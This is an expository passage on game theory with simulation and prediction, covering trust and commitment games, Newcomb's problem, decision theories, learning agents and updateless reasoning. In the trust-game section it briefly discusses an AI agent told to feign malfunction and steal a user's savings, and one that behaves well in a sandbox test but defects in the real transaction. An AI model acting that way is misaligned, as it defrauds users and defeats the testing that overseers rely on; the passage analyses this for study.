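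They define the value of information for each of Column's possible strategies. It is the average payoff Row would get by responding to each of Column's actual moves, minus the most Row could get by choosing without knowing the move. This is the difference between Good's two lines, with Column's move as the finding, so it is never negative. Row gains by simulating if the value of information exceeds c. If Row simulates sometimes but not always in equilibrium, the value of information must equal c.

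#### The commitment game

Kovařík and colleagues call the game with Up, Down, Left and Right the commitment game. So far Row has always simulated in it, but now suppose simulating is free and voluntary. The old equilibrium, in which Column plays Left and Row plays Down without simulating, still exists. Column is certain to play Left, so the value of information is zero and Row has no reason to simulate. But there is also a second equilibrium, in which Row simulates, Column plays Right, and Row gets 1 instead of 2.

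The old equilibrium is also no longer trembling-hand perfect, which means that it doesn't survive a small chance of mistakes. If there were a 1% chance that Column would play Right by accident, Row would average 1.98 by playing Down without simulating and 1.99 by simulating. Row would then always simulate, which would give Column reason to switch to Right.

Subtracting a penalty from Row's payoff whenever it simulates doesn't solve the problem unless the penalty is large enough to deter Row from simulating. With a penalty of 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which Column plays Right 90% of the time and Row simulates half the time, playing Up otherwise. Row's average payoff is 0.9 and Column's is 2. Row does worse than it would if simulation were impossible, but it can't gain by giving up simulation on its own, because Column's choice depends on how often it expects Row to simulate.

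#### The trust game

Simulation can also make cooperation possible. In one example, Alice is thinking of letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to pretend to malfunction and take all $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium, and Alice keeps her money in the bank.

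Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and see what the AI will do. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Simulate** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice can't simulate Bobble, the AI, every time in equilibrium. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly. She can't always trust blindly either, since Bobble would then defect. In the equilibrium with simulation, both randomize. Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 whenever Bobble would have defected, so she is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and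 $150,000 by defecting against blind trust, so it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

Alice wouldn't simulate more often if simulation were cheaper. At a cost of $1,000, she would still simulate five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent. But Bobble would defect only 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750.

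The improvement isn't guaranteed. In another equilibrium, Bobble defects so often that simulating isn't worth $7,000, so Alice walks out. With these payoffs, that happens when Bobble defects at least 72% of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues extend the result to what they call generalised trust games, where letting Column commit to an action would make both players better off than in any existing equilibrium. If simulating reduces Row's payoff by a small enough amount, and Row's way of breaking ties makes no difference to Column, all these games gain an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players. Simulation can also help in Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can each catch a hare alone but need each other to catch a stag. If Row is rewarded for simulating, Column can safely go after the stag, and the equilibrium in which both settle for hares disappears.

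#### The password game

In the third example, Row invites Column to join a business that will earn each of them 100. Column then puts its profit into an account with a four-letter password. Row can leave the account alone or try to guess the password. A correct guess gives Row 200 and Column −10. A wrong guess sends Row to jail, which gives Row −999 and Column 123.

Without simulation, Row doesn't try to guess the password, because there are 456,976 possibilities, and the business goes ahead. If Row can learn the password by simulating Column at a cost below 100, stealing becomes worthwhile. Column foresees this and declines to join. Both lose the 100 they would have earned, so both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use. Row would gladly promise not to simulate Column, but Column has no reason to believe Row would keep the promise once the partnership has made its money.

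Both players can also do best when simulation has an intermediate cost. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game that is unfair to Row if Row never simulates and unfair to Column if Row always does. Either player can refuse to take part, so neither profits if simulation is free or prohibitively expensive.

For games in general, they prove that deciding whether simulation makes both players better off is computationally hard. But if the payoffs contain no special coincidences and simulation takes few resources, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff matrix. One can therefore often check whether simulation would help in a particular game before making it available.

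The good results also depend on Alice simulating the same agent that will later handle her money. Bobble might give her fake code, or change the code after she has tested it. The agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real transaction, or it could cooperate in the test and defect afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as situations become more complicated and AI agents more capable.

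### When the simulator can't foresee random draws

The discussion so far has assumed that Row learns exactly what Column will do, even when Column decides at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The simulator learns the probability of each action an agent might take but not the result of the draw, as might happen if the agent used a source of randomness that nobody else could reproduce.

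In rock-paper-scissors, this makes simulation useless against a robot that chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability. But the robot must do the randomising itself. If its owner instead picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, the simulator can examine the chosen robot and beat it.

A random password protects the business partnership for the same reason. Row can learn how the password will be generated but not what it will be. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues use this to construct games where the weaker kind of simulation makes both players better off but the stronger kind does not.

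Hiding the draw can also destroy trust. In the paper's version of the trust game, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will either cooperate, which earns each of them $20,000, or steal all of the money. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000. If Bob planned to offer a robot that always cooperates, he could do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still lend after finding this out. He can keep lowering the rate to 83.3%, where Alice expects to gain nothing by lending. She would need a rate of 85% to recover the cost of simulating, but once she has spent the $2,000, it no longer affects whether she lends. Alice foresees that she won't recover the cost, so she doesn't simulate, and in the only equilibrium she doesn't lend.

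An option to trust Bob partially can restore cooperation. Suppose that under partial trust, cooperation yields $10,000 each and a theft transfers only $25,000, and that the robot can't tell whether Alice has chosen partial or full trust. If the robot's cooperation rate is below 88.2%, Alice prefers partial trust, which is worse for Bob. He therefore has a reason not to lower the rate past 88.2%, where full trust is still worth almost $5,900 to her. In equilibrium, Bob submits a robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time with 92% probability, and one that always steals with 8% probability. Alice simulates the robot about 31% of the time and otherwise chooses partial trust without simulating. On average, she gains about $3,400 and he gains about $17,200.

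The robot must be unable to see which arrangement Alice has chosen. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't produce an equilibrium better for both players if the simulated player observes the simulator's move before acting. A robot that could see Alice's choice could treat her badly under the safer arrangement, which would make full trust look better by comparison.

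In the commitment game, Row does worse when it can't predict Column's random draws. Suppose Row always simulates but sees only Column's probabilities. Column can play Left just under one third of the time and Right otherwise, and Row's best response is still Up. Column then averages almost 2.33 instead of 2, and Row averages about 0.67 instead of 1. Randomising protects Column's secret in the password game, but here it gives Column another way to exploit Row, because Row always simulates and responds to what it sees.

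### Conditions compared

The table shows how foresight affects Row when Row plays its best response. The numbers are Row's payoffs before and after it gains foresight. Column knows about the foresight in every line except the second.

| Condition | Row | Column | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only nature affects the result | Can't lose | Not involved | Frost: 7 to 8.8 |
| Column doesn't suspect foresight | Can't lose | Can gain or lose | Chicken, from the mixed equilibrium: 2.5 to 3 |
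| Zero-sum game | Can't lose | Can't gain | Guessing a number up to 10: −0.8 to 1 |
| Row has a dominant strategy | No difference | No difference | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Column exploits Row's response at Row's expense | Loses | Gains | Quantity competition: 16 to 9; commitment game: 2 to 1 |
| Column's best lead also benefits Row | Gains | Gains | Price competition: 16 to 25; trust game: 0 to 16.25 |
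| Cooperation depends on Column's secret | Loses | Loses | Password game: the 100 from the business is lost |
| Row can't foresee Column's random draw | No difference | No difference | Rock-paper-scissors against a robot that randomises evenly |

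## Newcomb's problem and the cost of being predictable

In Chicken, Column benefits when Row can foresee Column's move. In other problems the predicted player loses, because the predictor withholds something from anyone it expects to make a certain choice. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A highly reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows these rules but can't change what is in the opaque box.

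| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Philosophers call the two camps one-boxers and two-boxers. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that 31% of professional philosophers polled in 2020 were one-boxers and 39% favoured taking both boxes. Among specialists in decision theory, 73% favoured taking both.

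### How accuracy changes the payoffs

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. The average payoffs are then

- one-boxers: 1,000,000p
- two-boxers: 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

With the standard payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, one-boxing and two-boxing have the same expected value when the predictor is right with probability 0.5005. Above that, one-boxers end up richer on average, so the predictor has to be only slightly better than a coin toss.

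| Accuracy | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Taking one box is good news because it is evidence that the predictor expected that choice and put the million in the box. The agent therefore compares the averages above and takes one box whenever p exceeds 0.5005.

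Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Here that includes the contents of the opaque box. Let q be the agent's probability, before choosing, that the box contains the million. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever the values of q and p.

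Better prediction therefore never changes the causal agent's choice to take both boxes, but each extra percentage point of accuracy costs the agent $10,000 on average. Two-boxers get the $1 million only when the predictor mistakes them for one-boxers, so they depend on being hard to predict, much like Column in the number-guessing game.

Medical examples make a clearer case for attending to causes. Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a craving for chocolate, and chocolate itself is harmless. Eating chocolate is evidence of having the gene, but giving it up doesn't prevent the disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes Ellery Eells's reply that an evidential agent can eat the chocolate too. Once the agent notices its craving, eating provides no further evidence of the gene. By the same reasoning, an evidential agent who knew its own beliefs and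 desires well enough would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But causal and evidential decision theory can still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does.

The Prisoner's Dilemma resembles Newcomb's problem when the two players think alike. Each player's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate, but doesn't cause it. An evidential agent may therefore cooperate, while a causal agent defects.

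### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers sometimes ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, sets out the argument as follows:

1. In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow evidential decision theory are richer, on average, than agents who follow causal decision theory.
2. The best explanation is that evidential decision theory gives rational advice here and causal decision theory doesn't.
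3. So evidential decision theory gives rational advice here and causal decision theory doesn't.

The argument would be circular if the second premise were replaced with the principle that a choice is rational when it has the highest average return. Wells points out that this principle is evidential decision theory itself.

Two-boxers accept the first premise and reject the second. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied for them that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". There was usually no million available when the two-boxers chose, and they took all the money there was, while the one-boxers left $1,000 behind.

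Wells supports this reply with a variant in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tended to take one box and everyone else took both, one-boxers would be richer, but only because of their eyes. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which supporters of causal decision theory choose from a five-star menu and supporters of evidential decision theory choose between rotten meat and stale bread. The first group eats better because it has better options, so its meal is not evidence for its theory.

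These examples show that wealth isn't always a sign of rationality, but they differ from Newcomb's problem because a blue-eyed agent can take both boxes and still expect the million. Wells notes that an evidential agent who knew its own eye colour would take both, because its choice would no longer be evidence of what the boxes contain. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to whatever leads the agent to take one box or both, so an agent who takes both can rarely expect the million.

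The two sides then disagree about whom to compare. Suppose 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers face a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Ninety-nine one-boxers and one two-boxer find the million, so one-boxers are far richer overall. But among the 100 people whose opaque box is full, the two-boxer gets $1,000 more than each of the others, and among the 100 whose box is empty, the two-boxers each get $1,000 and the one-boxer gets nothing. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow presents the debate as a dialogue in which the one-boxer compares people who face the same problem again and again, and the two-boxer objects that those people didn't have the same opportunities.

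Lewis, though a two-boxer, thought that his reply could not settle the matter. He tried to construct a predictor that does to evidential agents what Newcomb's predictor does to causal ones, by leaving a million for whoever makes the choice that is irrational under evidential decision theory. If that choice were taking one box, then taking one box would be evidence of the million, which would make it rational under the theory. The same holds for taking both. The set-up contradicts itself, so one-boxers can consistently deny that a predictor could reward irrationality, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

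Wells constructs a different problem, in which evidential agents do end up poorer. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent must take the box, but chooses whether to pay $3,000 for it or take it free. A predictor forecasts the agent's choice and then sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it free. It is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light. Before choosing, the agent can look at the light or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

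Assume that the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on, paying for the box is a sure sign of the cheque, so an agent who pays gains $3,000. An agent who takes the box free has a one-third chance of the bill and gains about $2,667 on average. If the light is off, an agent who pays loses about $3,667 on average, and one who takes the box free always loses $4,000. An evidential agent who looks will therefore pay in either case and lose $2,000 on average. The agent foresees this, so it pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average. Both agents had the same chance of the cheque, so the evidential agent can't blame its worse result on unequal opportunities.

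Each kind of agent would avoid its loss if it could bind itself in advance. The evidential agent would commit to looking at the light and still taking the box for free. The causal agent would commit to taking one box before the predictor examined it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) points out that causal decision theory even recommends paying to make that commitment, because at that stage it still affects what goes into the box. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the commitment is worth up to $799,000, the difference between the average payoffs for taking one box and taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar compromise, in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box although taking one box is itself irrational. Neither approach helps an agent who first hears of the problem after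 the prediction.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Newcomb's problem is easier to dismiss as rigged against two-boxers because its predictor gives away a fortune for no obvious reason. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, from 1984, the predictor has an ordinary motive. A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert without cash, and a driver will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $100 when they arrive. He is good at telling who will pay.

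Once she is in town, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing, so a causal agent won't pay. An evidential agent won't pay either, because she already knows that the driver gave her the ride and can learn nothing more about it by paying. Brilliant's *Newcomb's Paradox* notes that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. Her promise in the desert may be sincere, but the driver can foresee that she will have no reason to keep it, so he leaves her there.

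Suppose she values the ride at $10,000 and the driver reads people correctly with probability p. A hitchhiker who would pay gains an average of $9,900p, and one who wouldn't gains an average of $10,000(1 − p). The one who would pay does better if p exceeds about 0.503. At 90% accuracy, the averages are $8,910 and $1,000. Being easy to read helps a hitchhiker who would keep her word and hurts one who wouldn't. An enforceable contract would solve the second hitchhiker's problem, as the bet did for Schelling's buyer.

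### The adversarial offer

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem still leaves with at least $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which a causal agent voluntarily loses money when it could have walked away without losing any.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right, so whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing $3. That box is worth 75 cents on average, which is 25 cents less than its price, so an evidential agent buys nothing.

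A causal agent treats the contents as fixed. Before choosing, he assigns probability p1 to her having predicted that he would buy the first box, p2 to the second and p0 to neither. These add up to 1. From his point of view,

- the first box contains $3 with probability p0 + p2
- the second box contains $3 with probability p0 + p1

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p0, so at least one of them must be one half or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so he buys it for an apparent gain of at least 50 cents. Once he has bought it, he can infer that she probably predicted his choice, and that he has paid $1 for a box worth 75 cents. He could have worked out beforehand that he would regret buying it.

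Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday, and he knows he will buy one and lose 25 cents on average. So he pays, although he could have kept all his money by declining both offers. This is a Dutch book, a series of deals that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

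#### Objections

The seller needs only a slight edge, which weakens the defence that nobody could predict a causal agent well enough. If she predicts the buyer's choice correctly 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the other box instead of $3. The causal buyer will think that at least one box is worth $1.05 or more, while the one he buys is worth 94.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against people. Anyone who has the source code of a program that doesn't randomise can predict it even more easily.

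The buyer might toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't foresee how it lands, he will find $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But orthodox causal decision theory doesn't require the toss, since he would make it only if the two boxes seemed equally good. The seller can also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. A causal agent then won't toss the coin, because doing so would cause the boxes to be emptied.

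Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that the argument relies on the opinions the buyer holds before he starts deliberating. On the version of causal decision theory that Schwarz prefers, an option must still look best when the buyer chooses it. The more he leans towards one box, the more confident he becomes that the seller foresaw this, and the better the other box looks. He should therefore remain undecided, and if the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he makes a profit on average. If she can foresee it, he has no stable choice. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is then intuitively better, but could understand someone who said that rationality doesn't settle the matter.

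This is a good answer to the claim that every causal agent must buy a box, but it leaves the predictable buyer without clear advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer make a similar point about ratificationism, the view that a choice is rational only if it is still best for an agent who knows they will make it. No option here passes that test. If the buyer knew he would buy one box, the other would look better, and if he knew he would buy neither, he would expect both to be full.

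Some defenders of causal decision theory might say that the offer is too strange to matter, or that Dutch books don't prove irrationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show causal decision theory at its most distinctive. They also distinguish the Dutch book from the causal agent's change of mind in Newcomb's problem. There, the agent has a good reason to commit to one box before the prediction and take both afterwards, because the prediction ends the agent's influence over the contents. In the Dutch book, nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that ends the agent's influence in this way.

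A modified causal theory could avoid some of the losses. If the buyer on Tuesday followed the plan he would have committed to on Monday, he would refuse to pay the 20 cents. But he would still buy a box if the seller offered them without the Monday stage. A more complete solution is to consider several sets of probabilities, including one in which the first box is probably empty and one in which the second probably is, and judge each option by its worst case. He would then decline both boxes in the adversarial offer and still take both in Newcomb's problem. He can therefore avoid the loss without one-boxing, even if the example is, as Oesterheld and Conitzer call it, a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory.

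### Predictors that follow a fixed rule

Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule. It has no payoffs and chooses no strategy, so it isn't a player in the game-theoretic sense. If it wanted to save money, it would leave the opaque box empty whatever it predicted, and everyone would take both boxes. The seller in the adversarial offer wants money, but the buyer's reasoning depends on the seller following her announced rule. If the seller were free to break it, she would do better to leave both boxes empty, and a buyer who expected this would buy neither. Parfit's driver is closest to an ordinary player. If the trip costs him less than $100, his best response is to take the hitchhiker whenever he expects her to pay.

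An agent that decides how it will choose before the prediction is made is in much the same position as a leader, except that the response follows a rule and needn't be anyone's best response. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) models environments that can respond to an agent in any way, including irrationally. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose cautious habits become known to other drivers.

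### What a learning program converges to

A reinforcement learner is a program that improves by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the standard model, the reward and the next situation depend on the current situation and the action. Bell and colleagues let the reward and the next situation depend directly on the policy as well.

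They study value-based learners, which keep an estimate of how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. When there is only one situation, a typical rule for updating the estimate Q(a) after action a brings reward r is

Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + αr

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the learner adjusts.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the probability x that the learner takes one box. Taking one box brings an average reward of 10x, and taking both brings 10x + 5. For any fixed x, the learner finds that taking both is better by 5, so it takes both more and more often. But its average reward is 5 + 5x, which falls from 10 to 5 as x falls from 1 to 0. The learner correctly estimates the value of each action under its current policy and still ends up with the worst policy.

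Bell and colleagues prove that any policy a value-based learner converges to must be ratifiable if the learner keeps trying every action, forms accurate estimates and in the end picks the action that looks best. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is the best one, given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops experimenting too early could settle on taking one box, but only because it hasn't learned enough about taking both.

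The result depends on what the predictor foresees. If it predicts each individual action, including the learner's experiments, then taking one box usually yields the million. Bell and colleagues note that the standard model can represent this version, and that an ordinary learner would come to take one box. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code may know the probability of each action without knowing which one the program will randomly pick.

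Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, an agent must be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts the agent will choose. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate can't converge to it. In simulations of a variant where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, learners that shift their probabilities more gradually reliably found that policy if they reduced their experimentation slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem that has a ratifiable policy, and prove that such learners almost surely never converge in it.

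These are early results about simple learners in very small problems. Bell and colleagues did not analyse methods that adjust the policy directly, and they expect most real environments to respond only partly to an agent's policy. They suggest that a learner could avoid the trouble by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions, but leave open how practical this would be.

Later work has begun to test alternatives. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the convergence result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It describes an agent that considers a range of possible probabilities and picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across that range is highest, much like the cautious buyer who declines both boxes. The agent works on Newcomb-like problems with a single situation, so we don't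 yet know how well the method would handle a long series of dependent choices.

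## When the agent can work out what the predictor did

By the time Parfit's hitchhiker had to pay, she knew that the driver had already given her the ride. Newcomb's problem changes in the same way if both boxes are transparent. The predictor now puts the $1,000,000 in one box only if it expects that the agent would take that box alone on seeing the money there. Because the agent can see inside the boxes, the choice is no longer evidence of what they contain, so evidential decision theory now recommends taking both, as causal decision theory does. A reliable predictor foresees this, so agents who follow either theory usually find that box empty and leave with only the $1,000 in the other.

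### Refusing to look

An evidential agent would do better not to look in the boxes before choosing. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and fills the million-dollar box if it expects the agent to end up taking only that box. If the agent doesn't look, it takes one box and averages $990,000. If it looks, it takes both, whatever it sees, and averages $11,000. It would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing the boxes, much as it paid $2,000 to avoid seeing the light in Wells's problem. Good's proof that free information can't hurt assumes that each finding is just as likely whether or not the decision-maker looks. That assumption fails here, because the box is usually full for agents who don't look and usually empty for agents who do.

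The blindfold does nothing for a causal agent, who takes both boxes anyway.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defines Newcomb's problem so that participants may know something about the predictor's method but not the actual prediction. An agent who can work out the prediction is therefore no longer facing Newcomb's problem. The definition also gives participants ample time to think, with pencil and paper if they want them. These conditions can conflict, because someone who knows the method in full and calculates well enough can work out the prediction, even blindfolded.

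### Agent simulates predictor

The AI researcher Gary Drescher devised a problem called "agent simulates predictor" based on this possibility. The million is in an opaque box again. The predictor has the agent's source code but too little computing power to run it, so it reasons in general terms about what such a program will do. The agent has the predictor's source code and enough computing power to run it.

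The agent runs the predictor's program and learns whether the box is full. It treats the answer as settled, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more either way. The predictor can work this out without running the agent, because it only needs to know that the agent will learn the prediction and then take whatever pays more. So the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent's simulation shows an empty box, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted.

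An evidential agent with less computing power could not have run the simulation, so it would not have known the prediction. It would have treated its own choice as evidence of what was predicted, taken one box, and found the million, which is $999,000 more than the agent with the extra computing power gets.

### Updateless decision theory

An agent could avoid this loss by not letting what it learns change its mind. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the two ideas behind it.

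One idea is to choose policies instead of actions. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. An updateless agent finds the policy that looked best before it observed anything, then takes the action that policy assigns to its actual observation. With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, the policy of taking one box on seeing the million is worth $1,000,000, and the policy of taking both is worth $1,000. So the agent takes only the box with the million, even though it can see the $1,000 in the other.

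In a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant of anything, because it reacts to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted.

Soto illustrates the theory with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A fair coin lands heads, and a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed tails, the predictor would have given the agent $1,000, but only if it expected the agent to pay on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a pure loss. The updateless agent still pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $450 (half of $1,000 minus half of $100) and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

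The other idea is about what the agent thinks its choice affects. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a wealthy AI system and a researcher who has a copy of its original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release it only if confident that the system will pay. A system that would refuse to pay would never face the threat.

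Suppose the system can modify itself to refuse such demands, but only after the researcher has obtained the code. A causal agent sees no benefit in the modification, because nothing it does now can affect the copy the researcher already has. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to avoid being modified. An updateless agent reasons that the copy runs the same algorithm and will reach the same conclusion, so it considers what would happen if the algorithm gave a particular answer everywhere it runs, including in the researcher's forecast.

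This is hard to make precise because a program has only one possible output for a given input, so asking what would follow from a different output means reasoning from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein give a partial solution that uses formal proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checking for each whether there is a proof from the axioms of arithmetic that some policy leads to it. It adopts the first policy for which one exists. No real computer could always tell whether such a proof exists, so they offer this as a definition of a good choice, not as a practical program.

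### A model with proofs

In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev used an agent of this kind to put Drescher's problem into mathematical form. The model treats the length of proof a program can search for and the strength of its axioms as separate abilities. The weaker axioms are Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. The stronger ones are ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that PA never proves a falsehood about numbers, which PA can't prove about itself.

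The argument relies on a lemma. Let A be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that A finishes within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof, of length about log N, that

A returns 1 if and only if PA proves that A returns 1.

If PA proves that A returns 1, then A does return 1, because ZFC can show that PA is reliable. Conversely, if A returns 1, PA has a proof of this that traces the program's run step by step. This proof may be enormously long, but ZFC only has to show that it exists.

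#### The agent has the stronger axioms

In a companion to Slepnev's case, the agent reasons with ZFC but can search only for proofs up to a fixed length. The predictor reasons with PA and can search for much longer proofs. It fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000. If it finds none, it looks for a proof of $1,000,000, then of $1,000, then of $0. It acts on the first proof it finds, and takes both boxes if it finds none at all. The result follows in three steps:

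1. By the lemma, ZFC quickly proves that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does. The predictor fills the box in just that case, so ZFC also proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000.
2. The agent finds no proof that taking both leads to $1,001,000. If it found one, it would take both, PA would prove this, and the predictor would leave the box empty. ZFC would then have contradicted itself.
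3. The agent goes on to look for $1,000,000, finds the proof from step 1 and takes one box. PA can verify this by writing out the agent's run, so the predictor fills the box.

#### The predictor has the stronger axioms

Slepnev's own case swaps these abilities. The predictor reasons with ZFC but can search only for proofs up to a fixed length, while the agent reasons with PA and can search for much longer ones.

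1. The agent's search is long enough to cover everything the predictor does, so PA proves either that the box is full or that it is empty.
2. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000, and the agent takes both.
3. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both leads to $1,000. The agent can't find a proof of anything better. It would act on such a proof, and PA's reliability means that the better payoff would then have to come true, which is impossible with an empty box. So it takes both again.
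4. ZFC can establish all of this in a short proof, without going through the agent's long search. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

| | Agent has stronger axioms | Predictor has stronger axioms |
|---|---|---|
| **Longer search** | Predictor | Agent |
| **Agent takes** | One box | Both boxes |
| **Agent gets** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The agent follows the same procedure in both columns. In the left column, it can prove that the prediction will match its choice, but it can't calculate the prediction separately. In the right column, it can calculate the prediction, and once it has, its choice no longer seems to affect what is in the box.

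### The number-writing game

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a game in which the weaker party gains directly. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both receive nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the agent but knows that it is a powerful predictor.

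If the human writes h, the agent's best response is 10 − h. The human can therefore write 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1, which gives the human $9 and the agent $1. Writing 10 would be riskier, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0. Two players without foresight might well have settled on 5 each, in which case the agent's ability costs it $4.

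Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev's 2011 post. In a forum discussion, *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, one participant says they did not find the game in that post and claims to have devised it. They also believe that Drescher's problem is a distillation of the game, and that the game captures something about real bargaining.

Writing 9 can be the human's better choice even if the agent's foresight is imperfect. Suppose the agent recognises a 9 with probability p, and otherwise expects a 5 and writes 5 itself. Writing 9 then earns the human 9p on average, while writing 5 earns a certain 5, so 9 is better if p exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* analyses a smaller version, with numbers from 0 to 3, and finds a threshold of 50%. These thresholds are low because a failed bargain just leaves both players with nothing.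 In Chicken, where a crash can be far worse than giving way, the threshold can be much higher.

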